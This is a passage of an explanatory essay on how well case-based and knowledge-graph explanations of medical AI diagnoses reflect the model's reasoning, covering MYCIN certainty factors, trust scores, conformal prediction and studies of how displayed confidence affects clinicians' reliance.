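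Because of this mismatch, an explanation can contradict the prediction it is meant to support. Dodge and colleagues had earlier cited people with identical recorded details to explain predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of those people had the outcome that the model predicted. The equivalent for the invented patient would be an answer of "syncope" with a note that 3 of the 10 most similar patients had syncope and the other 7 had epileptic seizures. A nearest-neighbour classifier that chose the most common diagnosis among those ten would have given "epileptic seizure".

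Dodge is right that the three patients with syncope don't explain the model's answer. But the count accurately describes the records, and a doctor might be glad to see it because it is a good reason to doubt the answer. It becomes misleading when the screen presents it as the system's reason, for instance with the words "syncope, because of these similar patients". A heading such as "outcomes of similar patients" would avoid the false claim, although some doctors would probably still take the count to be the system's reason.

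### Twin systems

Keane and Kenny answer this objection with twin systems, in which a case-based program explains a neural network's predictions. Both use the same dataset, and the case-based program takes its feature weights from the network. In the earlier similarity calculation, the developers chose how much the jerks counted, but in a twin system the jerks would count for as much as they did in the network's prediction.

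The weights can be global (the same for every patient) or local (calculated separately for each patient). Local weights make more sense if jerking affects the prediction for some patients but hardly matters for others. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) traces an early local method to an Irish group in the mid-2000s. As Keane and Kenny describe it, the program made many slightly altered copies of the new case and recorded the network's answer to each. It then fitted a linear formula to those answers and used the formula's coefficients as weights when it searched for similar cases.

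Later twins look inside the network. A neural network turns a patient's details into internal features, each with an activation, or strength. Many methods look for past cases with similar activations. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a search that uses contributions, which are the activations multiplied by the weights of their connections to the predicted diagnosis:

contribution = activation × connection weight

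The difference can change which patient the doctor sees. Suppose a network has two internal features, with connection weights to "syncope" of 0.1 and 2:

| | Activations | Difference from the new patient | Contributions | Difference from the new patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient | 0.9 and 0.2 | | 0.09 and 0.4 | |
| Past patient A | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 and 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Past patient B | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 and 0.4 | 0.08 |

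Patient A is nearer by activation because the first feature matches exactly, but that feature hardly affects the prediction. Patient B matches on the feature that does affect the prediction, so a search by contribution returns Patient B.

Keane and Kenny report that DeepLIFT, a method for calculating such contributions, performed best in tests of several weighting schemes. In one of their examples, the retrieved cases expose the cause of an error. A network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and its twin retrieved training images that looked like sixes but were labelled 0. Similarly, a diagnostic network might classify a seizure as a faint because its training records included seizures that doctors had misdiagnosed as faints. A doctor who read those records might recognise the mistake.

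Twin systems partly address Dodge's objection. The network's own weights determine which cases the doctor sees, so the cases give some information about how the network made its prediction. But the network didn't make that prediction by comparing the new patient with those cases. The twin approximates the network, and someone has to measure how closely the two match, as Miyachi and colleagues did with their nearest-neighbour stand-in.

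According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, a search by contribution finds neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the new case. The explanation is then less likely to cite a case that contradicts the prediction, but it may leave out similar patients who had a different diagnosis. The doctor would also need to see a nearest unlike neighbour, which is the most similar case with a different diagnosis.

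The doctor also can't tell from a past record alone which of its features influenced the system's answer. Keane and Kenny suggest showing only the five most predictive features when a case has more than 30. For images, they add a map of the area that contributed most. In one example, the network recognised a 4, and the map highlighted the gap at the top that distinguishes it from a 9.

### Checks for a buyer or auditor

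A buyer or auditor can test an explanation's faithfulness without understanding every part of the system. They should first ask what produced the answer, whether the same process produced the explanation, and whether anyone filters or replaces the reasons before the doctor sees them. If anyone does, the buyer or auditor can ask for the unedited reasons and compare them with what the doctor sees.

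They can then change the evidence and run the system again:

| Change | Result to expect if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| Delete the cited link | The answer changes or its score falls |
| Delete a link that the explanation doesn't cite | Less effect than deleting the cited link |
| Replace the cited links with those for another diagnosis | The answer changes or its score falls |
| Change a cited finding, such as quick recovery to ten minutes of confusion | The answer or its score changes, and so does the explanation |
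| Delete the cited cases from a nearest-neighbour system | The votes change, and so does the answer if enough of them go |

The invented patient's long standing and quick recovery both favour syncope, so a system that used both might keep its answer after losing either. The auditor should therefore also delete related links together, and should repeat the tests on many patients. The new explanations are also worth reading. If the system cites a different link just as confidently each time, as the model often did in the Alzheimer's audit, a citation is poor evidence of what the answer depends on.

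Deleting a link can also change the answer by giving the system a reason against it, because the system may take the missing link as evidence that no such relation exists. This apparently happened in one of the tests by Du and colleagues, where the model's accuracy was 91.3% with complete lists of links and 71.8% when the lists stopped at 12. In a deletion test, the auditor should therefore also try telling the system that the list is incomplete, although Du and colleagues found that such a warning helped with only one of the kinds of question they tried.

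Cases need different handling because deleting a single case may not change the answer. If the invented system counts the votes of ten neighbours, and 7 had syncope, 2 had an epileptic seizure and 1 had a psychogenic seizure, syncope still wins after one patient with syncope is deleted. Deleting three would change the answer if the next three nearest patients all had epileptic seizures, because the vote would then be 5 to 4 for epilepsy.

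With a twin system, deleting a case from the database changes only the explanation, since the network has already learned from that case. To see any effect on the answer, the auditor would have to retrain the network without that case, and probably without a group of similar cases. An easier test is to change the features that the new patient shares with the cited case. Suppose the explanation cites a quick recovery in both patients. If the auditor changes the new patient's record to show ten minutes of confusion and the network gives the same answer with the same score, the resemblance probably had little to do with the prediction.

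## What each kind of explanation says about confidence

An explanation can pass these tests and still leave the doctor unsure how likely the answer is to be right. The causal path from standing to syncope gives no level of confidence unless someone adds a number, and people have tried for decades to attach numbers to expert knowledge. A count from past cases, such as 7 of the 10 most similar patients, needs nearly as much work before a doctor can use it as a probability.

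### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN's developers needed numbers because their medical experts rarely spoke in certainties. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the MYCIN team, the experts used phrases such as "lends credence to". The team first tried to express the strength of each rule as a probability, but later settled on certainty factors. A certainty factor of 1 means the evidence proves the conclusion, −1 means the evidence disproves it, and 0 means the evidence makes no difference.

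When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them like this:

combined certainty factor = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

Suppose one rule supports syncope at 0.6 because the patient had been standing for a long time, and another supports it at 0.5 because the patient recovered quickly. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of it, so the combined confidence is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

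This doesn't mean that the patient has an 80% chance of syncope. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, which he first presented in 1985, stresses that a certainty factor measures a change in belief. MYCIN's creators originally defined it, for evidence that supports a conclusion, as:

certainty factor = (probability after the evidence − probability before it) ÷ (1 − probability before it)

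A large change can still leave a diagnosis less likely than one that was probable from the start. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, gives an example with two hypotheses, which could be two conditions that a patient can have at the same time:

| | Probability before | Probability after | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | 80% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Second condition | 20% | 80% | 0.75 |

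A program that ranked the conditions by certainty factor would put the less likely one first. The MYCIN team accepted that this would be a problem for a program that had to pick a single best diagnosis, but MYCIN kept a group of leading candidates, and one drug often treats several organisms. The problem also doesn't always arise. *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity*, a 1992 working paper, cites earlier research showing that certainty factors and probabilities rank hypotheses in the same order under some independence assumptions.

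Some of MYCIN's certainty factors also reflected how dangerous an infection was. The rule about burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics, because the experts wanted to be sure that MYCIN considered it. A doctor who saw a high certainty factor couldn't tell whether the bacterium was a likely cause or had been given extra weight because it was dangerous.

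The result also depended on the choice of formula. MYCIN originally combined the evidence for a conclusion and the evidence against it separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might give 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would reduce this to 0.199, just under the 0.2 needed for MYCIN to act on a conclusion. The team thought this was unreasonable and changed the formula in about 1977, so that the same evidence gave about 0.99.

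In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered by rounding every certainty factor in MYCIN's rules to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five of ten cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only one. This is reassuring about the treatment, but it also suggests that a doctor shouldn't read much into the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

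### Probabilities in a Bayesian network

Heckerman proposed a new definition that makes the role of the starting probability easier to see. Under one version of it, a certainty factor tells you how much to multiply the odds of a diagnosis:

multiplier = (1 + certainty factor) ÷ (1 − certainty factor)

A certainty factor of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 9. This raises the probability of a diagnosis from 10% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%, depending on how likely it was before the evidence. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but a doctor would probably act differently at 50% than at 90%.

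A Bayesian network, the kind of model Liedeker and colleagues used for blackouts, starts with a probability for each diagnosis based on how common it is, then updates these probabilities as findings come in. If the patient must have exactly one of the three conditions, the three probabilities add up to 100%, so the doctor can see how much of the remaining probability belongs to epilepsy.

A network can also represent findings that tend to occur together. Heckerman showed that MYCIN's way of combining rules makes sense only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among patients with the condition and among those without it. If two rules for syncope both relied on the quick recovery, MYCIN's formula would count that finding twice. Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that such networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors,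 which Shortliffe had helped create.

Engineers face the same choice when they diagnose faults in machines. Bouhadra and Forest (2024), in *Knowledge-based and Expert Systems in Prognostics and Health Management*, survey Bayesian networks and two alternatives. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "the bearing is hot" can be partly true. Dempster-Shafer theory lets a program leave some belief unassigned to either of two faults when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

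A Bayesian network's probabilities come from experts' estimates or from past records, so they need checking like any other model's. Doctors also need to see these probabilities. Physicians in the study by Liedeker and colleagues complained that nobody had told them how uncertain the predictions were.

### Longer and neater paths

Each uncertain link in a causal path is another place where the reasoning could fail, even though a long path can look thorough. MYCIN's developers multiplied certainty factors along a chain. In one of their examples, three links of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 gave just under 0.2, too weak for the program to use.

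The invented patient's path has five links, from long standing to syncope. If each link had a certainty factor of 0.9, the whole path would get 0.59. A developer could describe the same physiology in two links of 0.9, which would give the path 0.81. The patient is no more likely to have fainted in the second version, which only writes out fewer steps, so the length of a path is a poor reason to be more or less confident in it.

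Adding more separate reasons can be misleading too. Ten rules, each with a certainty factor of 0.2, combine to 0.89 under MYCIN's formula. That might be fair if the rules were independent, but a large knowledge graph can easily contain ten versions of the same reason.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their average confidence was 3.66 at first and 3.61 after they saw the AI's answer, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation didn't make them more accurate than the AI's answer alone had.

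Similarly, 16 clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) were significantly more confident in their diagnoses, but not significantly more accurate, when they used an assistant designed to make its predictions easy to inspect. The study compared using this assistant with using none, so the predictions themselves, rather than the ability to inspect them, may have raised the clinicians' confidence.

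### What 7 out of 10 can mean

Ten patients are a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a percentage from a sample of *n* people. If *p* is the share with syncope, the 95% interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

| Similar patients | Number with syncope | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
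| 10 | 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 56% to 81% |

If the ten were a random sample of patients like this one, the true share with syncope could plausibly be from 40% to 89%, so syncope might be less likely than not.

Using 50 patients instead of ten narrows the interval but includes people who are less similar. The closest ten might all be young adults who collapsed after standing, while the next 40 might include people in their sixties who collapsed in a chair. The interval reflects only chance variation in which patients were sampled, so it can get narrower while the comparison gets worse. It also depends on the recorded diagnoses being correct.

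The mix of patients in the case base matters as well. Developers sometimes include equal numbers of each diagnosis so that the rarer ones have enough examples. In that case, the 7, 2 and 1 need reweighting before they apply to a real clinic. The program multiplies each count by how common the diagnosis is among the clinic's patients, then divides by the total:

| Diagnosis | Similar patients | Clinic where 70% have syncope, 20% epileptic seizures and 10% psychogenic seizures | Clinic where 20% have syncope, 60% epileptic seizures and 20% psychogenic seizures |
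|---|---|---|---|
| Syncope | 7 | 7 × 0.7 = 4.9, or 91% | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, or 50% |
| Epileptic seizure | 2 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, or 7% | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or 43% |
| Psychogenic seizure | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 2% | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, or 7% |

So the same ten records could support a 91% chance of syncope in a general clinic and a 50% chance in a clinic that mostly sees epilepsy. If the case base already has the same mix of diagnoses as the clinic, reweighting it would count the local rates twice.

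The calculation assumes that patients with the same diagnosis have much the same findings in both clinics. It also doesn't correct for the small sample. If one of the seven patients with syncope had instead had an epileptic seizure, the second clinic's figures would be 38% for syncope and 56% for an epileptic seizure, making an epileptic seizure the most likely diagnosis.

### Patients unlike any in the case base

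The clinicians who tried Lamy's display noticed that the nearest neighbours are sometimes quite unlike the new patient. A count of 7 out of 10 then means much less than it would among close matches.

Developers can set a warning threshold by measuring how similar each past patient is to their nearest neighbour. For example, if 99% of past patients have a neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.8, but a new patient's best match is 0.5, the program could warn the doctor.

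An answer that comes with the warning may still be right. A pregnant woman who collapses after standing may have no close match in the database and still have simply fainted. A patient may also be in danger when no warning appears, because the program can compare only what people recorded. A patient might closely match ten others on every recorded finding but be the only one with a family history of sudden death.

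### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances to check a model's answer. Their trust score is:

trust score = distance to the nearest other diagnosis ÷ distance to the predicted diagnosis

If the new patient is at a distance of 2 from past patients with syncope and 3 from those with epileptic seizures, an answer of "syncope" has a trust score of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. An answer of "epileptic seizure" would have a score of 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. A score below 1 means another diagnosis is closer than the one the model chose.

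Before measuring distances, the program can remove the most isolated patients within each diagnosis. This stops a single odd record from making a diagnosis look close, but it could also remove patients who really have an unusual form of the disease, whose records a doctor might have wanted to see.

Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified correct answers better than the model's own confidence did when the data had a small or medium number of features. It did less well when the data had very many features, as images do, and the results depended on how the program represented the data when it measured distance.

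Jiang and colleagues also proved a guarantee, though it is narrower than the name "trust score" might suggest. Under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Even that classifier can be wrong. If some faints and seizures look identical in the recorded findings, no program can separate them reliably, and a patient in that group could have a high trust score and the wrong diagnosis. They say the score can predict when a model is making an unreasonable decision, but not necessarily when it is making a mistake.

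The trust score is a ratio, so it also doesn't show how far the patient is from past cases. Distances of 20 and 30 give the same score, 1.5, as distances of 2 and 3. A system that displays the score should therefore keep the separate warning about unfamiliar patients.

The trust score is useful partly because a model's confidence can differ from what the neighbouring cases suggest. A neural network might assign 95% confidence to syncope when only 3 of the 10 most similar patients had it. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model's confidence is often inaccurate, and that higher confidence doesn't always mean a better chance of being right. But the neighbours aren't necessarily more reliable, since a badly chosen weight could have led to the wrong patients being selected.

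*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) presents NeighborAgg, which learns from past cases how to combine a model's confidence with evidence from the patient's or customer's nearest neighbours. In a test on credit card defaults, it generally lowered the confidence score when the model was wrong, and lowered it most when there were many similar cases. It raised the score when the model was right and had many similar cases to support it. For a doctor, though, a single combined score would hide any disagreement between the model and the similar cases, and that disagreement may be the best reason to look more closely at the patient.

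### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It works with almost any existing model. For blackouts, a common version would go like this:

1. The developers take 99 patients with known diagnoses whom they didn't use to train the model.
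2. They give each patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. To be right 90% of the time, they sort the scores and use the 90th lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

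If the model gives the invented patient 70% for syncope, 20% for an epileptic seizure and 10% for a psychogenic seizure, the program lists syncope and epileptic seizure. The doctor then knows that epilepsy is still possible.

The method guarantees that the set will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the main condition for this, which is that the new patient and the earlier ones are exchangeable. Roughly, this means they come from the same population, so their order doesn't matter. A hospital that calibrated its system on older patients and then used it on students would break this condition.

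The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that screen for eye disease. For some of them, sets built directly from the model's probabilities contained the right answer less than 38% of the time, and in a few cases almost never. Sets built with conformal prediction contained it much more often, even though the method didn't make the probabilities more accurate.

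A program can meet a target on average and still miss every patient with a particular condition. In the blackout study by Wardrope and colleagues, a program that always listed "syncope or epileptic seizure" would have included the correct diagnosis for 72 of the 78 patients (92%). That would have met a 90% target, but the program would have missed every patient with psychogenic seizures.

The confidence level guarantees how often a program's lists of diagnoses will include the correct one across many patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a program that lists diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level, and incorrectly describes this as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. For a patient with unusual findings, the probability could be much lower. Developers can set a higher confidence level, but the program will then list more diagnoses,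 and a list of all three possible diseases would not help the doctor choose between them.

The number of calibration patients matters too. Under the condition in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a program calibrated on fewer than 19 patients has to list every diagnosis to guarantee that its sets include the right one 95% of the time. The ten nearest neighbours would therefore be too few. Even with 19 patients, accuracy could vary widely. If many hospitals each calibrated the same system on 19 patients, the sets would include the right diagnosis 95% of the time overall, but less than 90% of the time at about one hospital in seven. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on calibration sets that are too small because the guarantee technically holds at any size.

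Showing that serious mistakes are rare takes far more data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to show that severe errors stayed below a set limit in three collections of medical images. With a limit of 5%, the evidence supported an overall claim in two of them. With a limit of 1%, it didn't in any, and even a perfect record wouldn't have helped because there were too few severe cases. For example, to be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of epileptic seizures, a hospital would need to test it on about 300 of them without a miss, and the blackout study had 14.

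Within these limits, a set can be useful when the model's first choice is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the set contained the correct label for 79.7% of the cancer samples that the model misclassified. For one breast cancer patient, the options in the set differed mainly in the level of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, so the set suggested a further HER2 test. However, a large set will often include the correct label, so the percentage means little unless the reader knows how large the sets were.

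### How people respond to displayed confidence

Better confidence figures help only if people use them well. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to use the AI's. Some also saw the AI's confidence, worded as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar individuals. This figure was the model's own probability, which the researchers had checked against actual outcomes, although the wording suggests a count of past cases.

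People who saw the AI's confidence level relied on the AI more when it was over 80% confident, and seemed to rely on it less when it was under 60% confident. People who didn't see the confidence level relied on the AI about equally at every level. Seeing it didn't make people's final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the AI was unsure, participants had nothing better to use. A doctor who can question a witness or order an electrocardiogram may have better information in those cases.

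Another nine people saw an explanation instead of the confidence level. This was a bar chart of how much each detail, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. It had no detectable effect on when they trusted the AI or on their accuracy. With only nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The chart was also quite different from a causal path or a set of similar cases.

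In a later study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with help from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI's confidence was under 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. According to the abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust, but the results show no significant increase. Accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points lower when the AI was highly confident, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance. The difference is small, and tiredness could also have contributed, because everyone used the version without confidence scores first.

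In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference to their confidence.

A range can be harder to understand than a single percentage. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested forecasts of staffing needs with 16 hospital staff. Shaded bands on the forecasts showed the range of likely values, with wider bands meaning more uncertainty. Participants scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at identifying the days that needed action, but only 0.38 at identifying the days with the least uncertain forecasts of patients' needs. Adding the bands also reduced their confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Lower confidence may be appropriate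 when a forecast is uncertain, but these participants often didn't know which forecasts were uncertain.

Expressing the uncertainty in words has a similar drawback. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that people's decisions to accept an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence.

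Giving a reason for the AI's uncertainty may help more than giving a number alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence barely predicted whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested this idea with medical experts. Uncertainty scores alone didn't stop them from being overconfident in the model's predictions. When they also saw what was causing the uncertainty, they generally became more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones that the model had marked as uncertain. Results were mixed when the model was wrong but had little uncertainty. Some experts became more confident in these wrong answers, explaining that the model's sources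 of uncertainty matched their own. For the invented patient, a doctor might be reassured that the system also listed the uncounted jerks as a source of uncertainty, when the real danger was a heart rhythm that neither had considered.

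## Whether people judge the advice better

An explanation can reassure a doctor without helping the doctor spot a wrong diagnosis. No published experiment appears to compare a knowledge graph directly with a case base, so the evidence about which one helps more comes from studies that used substitutes for one or both. Several of these studies tested members of the public instead of doctors.

### Which explanation people find convincing

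Rules and cases have been compared since at least 2003, when Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey published *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*. Their program predicted people's blood alcohol levels and explained its predictions by citing either a similar past drinker or a rule. People found the cases more convincing. This result favours a case base, but a rule about alcohol explains much less than a path through a knowledge graph. A convincing case also does harm if the prediction is wrong, and neither these ratings nor those that Gates, Leake and Wilkerson later collected can show whether people would notice the error.

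*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) describes a system that explains its diagnoses of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, much as dermatologists would. Dermatologists trusted it more than an AI without such explanations and were more confident in their own diagnoses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models*, describe a program for traditional Chinese medicine that draws a knowledge graph linking a patient's symptoms to possible diagnoses. They report that adding the graph raised the average score on five trust-related questions from 2.22 to 2.97 out of 5. But a language model played the patient in all 30 cases, and another language model gave the scores. Real patients may respond differently, and Wang and colleagues say that a study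 with practitioners is still necessary.

Even if people reacted the same way, more trust might not be an improvement. In a separate test, the program's first choice of diagnosis was right for 47% of records, so someone who trusted it more would often be trusting a wrong answer.

### Rules help people name the reason

The closest comparison of rules and examples is *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments with 45 people in each. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes. An invented system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal, depending on factors such as sleep, exercise and temperature.

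Participants saw a rule, a pair of examples or no explanation. In one illustration, the temperature is 8°C and the system advises a lower dose. The rule is that the system advises a lower dose below 10°C and a normal dose above 30°C. The examples are a day at 7°C, when a lower dose proved correct, and a day at 31°C, when a normal dose did. The second example is something like a nearest unlike neighbour, which many case-based displays leave out.

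The rules are a weaker substitute for expert knowledge. They show where the system changes its advice but not why temperature affects the dose. Similarly, MYCIN could display its rule about tetracycline without explaining the drug's effect on teeth.

The first experiment tested understanding. Participants practised on 18 situations with the system's advice and their group's explanation, if any, then saw 30 new situations without either. For each one, they predicted what the system would advise and chose which of three factors had decided it. People who had practised with rules were significantly better at choosing the factor than people in either other group. Examples made no significant difference to this choice, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions.

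People can learn that temperature matters without learning how hot it has to be. The task may also have left little room for improvement, because people with no explanation already chose the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Van der Waa and colleagues add that people might need more than 18 situations to learn from examples, since they have to work out for themselves where the advice changes.

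People were poor judges of their own understanding. Those who saw rules felt they understood the system better than those who saw no explanation did. But across all participants, how well people thought they understood the system did not correlate with how well they predicted its advice. A doctor who says a causal path makes the system clear may likewise be unable to predict what it would advise if the patient had stayed confused for ten minutes.

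Several participants wanted to know why a rule held. A causal path from a knowledge graph could have shown them the reason, so it might have worked better than these rules.

### Following more advice, right or wrong

The other insulin experiment, with 45 different people, tested what participants did with the advice. This time, a third of the system's advice was wrong because some of its thresholds were off. For example, it counted a day as hot only above 31°C, when the correct threshold was 26°C. Participants practised on 18 situations and found out after each one whether they had chosen the right dose. They then made 30 decisions while they could see the system's advice and any explanation.

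Explanations based on rules and on examples both made people follow the advice more often, and their effects did not differ significantly. The evidence is stronger for examples, because the result for rules was barely significant, and only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person who had followed the advice a third of the time.

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's decisions. Both groups that saw explanations did slightly better than the group that saw none, but they could have done so without judging the advice any better. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept 12 more pieces of advice out of every 100, regardless of quality. If two thirds of the advice is right, they gain 8 correct decisions and lose 4.

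The rules did contain the information people needed to catch the system's mistakes. Anyone who knew that the correct threshold was 26°C could see that 31°C was wrong. Participants had to learn the correct threshold from feedback on 18 situations, whereas a doctor might already know the equivalent medical fact. Rules could therefore help doctors more than they helped these participants, at least when the mistake concerns something doctors know.

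Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), tested whether the best type of explanation depends on the AI's confidence. Their task was stock trading. An AI predicted whether a share price would rise over the next week, and 184 people with little or no trading experience decided whether to buy or sell. Each person made four decisions, one without an explanation and one with each of three types:

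| Type | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Inductive | The three most similar past days for that stock |
| Abductive | The current market indicators, coloured to show how each one pushed the prediction up or down |
| Deductive | A rule extracted from the AI model, with a threshold for each indicator |

The inductive display is a poor substitute for a case base because it listed the AI's prediction for each past day but not how the price then moved. A past patient's record without the final diagnosis would be similarly unhelpful.

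When the AI was confident, people made the right decision 52.5% of the time with the abductive display, 50.5% with the deductive one and 43.0% with the inductive one. Cau and colleagues conclude that abductive and deductive explanations suit a confident AI. However, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The significant results behind this conclusion also come from a comparison with people who saw no explanation, who did unusually badly when the AI was confident.

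The statistical model that Cau and colleagues report implies these rates of agreement with the AI:

| Explanation | Confident AI: right | Confident AI: wrong | Unsure AI: right | Unsure AI: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 63% | 46% | 37% |
| Inductive | 39% | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Abductive | 46% | 41% | 33% | 52% |
| Deductive | 55% | 54% | 39% | 55% |

When the AI was confident, people who saw a rule accepted its right and wrong predictions almost equally often. People who saw the abductive display did slightly better. When the AI was unsure, people who saw either explanation accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones, and people who saw no explanation did best. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 46 decisions, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

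The displayed confidence was also misleading, because Cau and colleagues chose predictions so that half were wrong at every confidence level, including those labelled 75% to 90% confident. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had found that people relied more on an AI when it was confident, which is sensible only if confident answers are right more often.

Participants also knew too little about share prices to check the AI's reasons, whereas a doctor can check an explanation against their medical training and the patient. Cau and colleagues expect examples to work better with images because people can easily see a resemblance.

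### Clinicians with advice that was always right

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested examples of this kind on 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Clinicians need to distinguish strep throat, a bacterial infection, from viral sore throats, which antibiotics don't help. The participants saw each patient's symptoms and a photograph of the throat.

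For the first four patients, participants used the Modified Centor Score, an established clinical rule that adds up points for age, fever, swollen glands, material on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. For the next four, they saw a diagnosis from a mock-up AI, with one of three kinds of support. One group saw figures for the AI's accuracy, and another saw how much each visible sign, such as redness or pus, had contributed to the diagnosis. The third group saw four other patients' throats, two with the same diagnosis as the AI had given and two with the opposite one.

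This comes close to comparing expert knowledge with past cases, since medical organisations endorse the score:

| | Centor Score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with contributions | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with strep correctly identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Patients without strep correctly identified | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
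| Stated trust, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

The score did very poorly, but its comparison with the AI was unfair. The AI's advice was "positive" or "negative", while the score gave a likelihood of strep. For the patients who had strep, that likelihood was only 11% to 17%. A clinician could sensibly predict that such a patient didn't have strep, and the researchers would count this as disagreement with the score. The score and the AI's advice were also given for different patients.

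Comparing the three versions of the AI is fairer. Clinicians who saw examples agreed with the AI more often than those who saw contributions, and ruled out strep in more of the patients who didn't have it. All three groups identified about the same share of the patients who did. Agreement did not differ significantly between clinicians who saw examples and those who saw accuracy figures, so the study doesn't show that past cases work better than reporting the AI's tested performance.

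Participants said they trusted the versions with accuracy figures or contributions significantly less than the Centor Score. Their trust in the version with examples did not differ significantly from their trust in the score.

Testing rates followed a similar pattern. With accuracy figures or contributions, clinicians sent significantly more patients without strep for a confirmatory test than with the score. The increase with examples was not significant.

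Clinicians' reported trust therefore matched how often they asked for a test, but not how often they agreed with the advice. They agreed with every version of the AI more often than with the score, including the versions they trusted less. Some of this gap probably comes from how the score presented its advice. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the AI influenced clinicians even though they consciously distrusted it.

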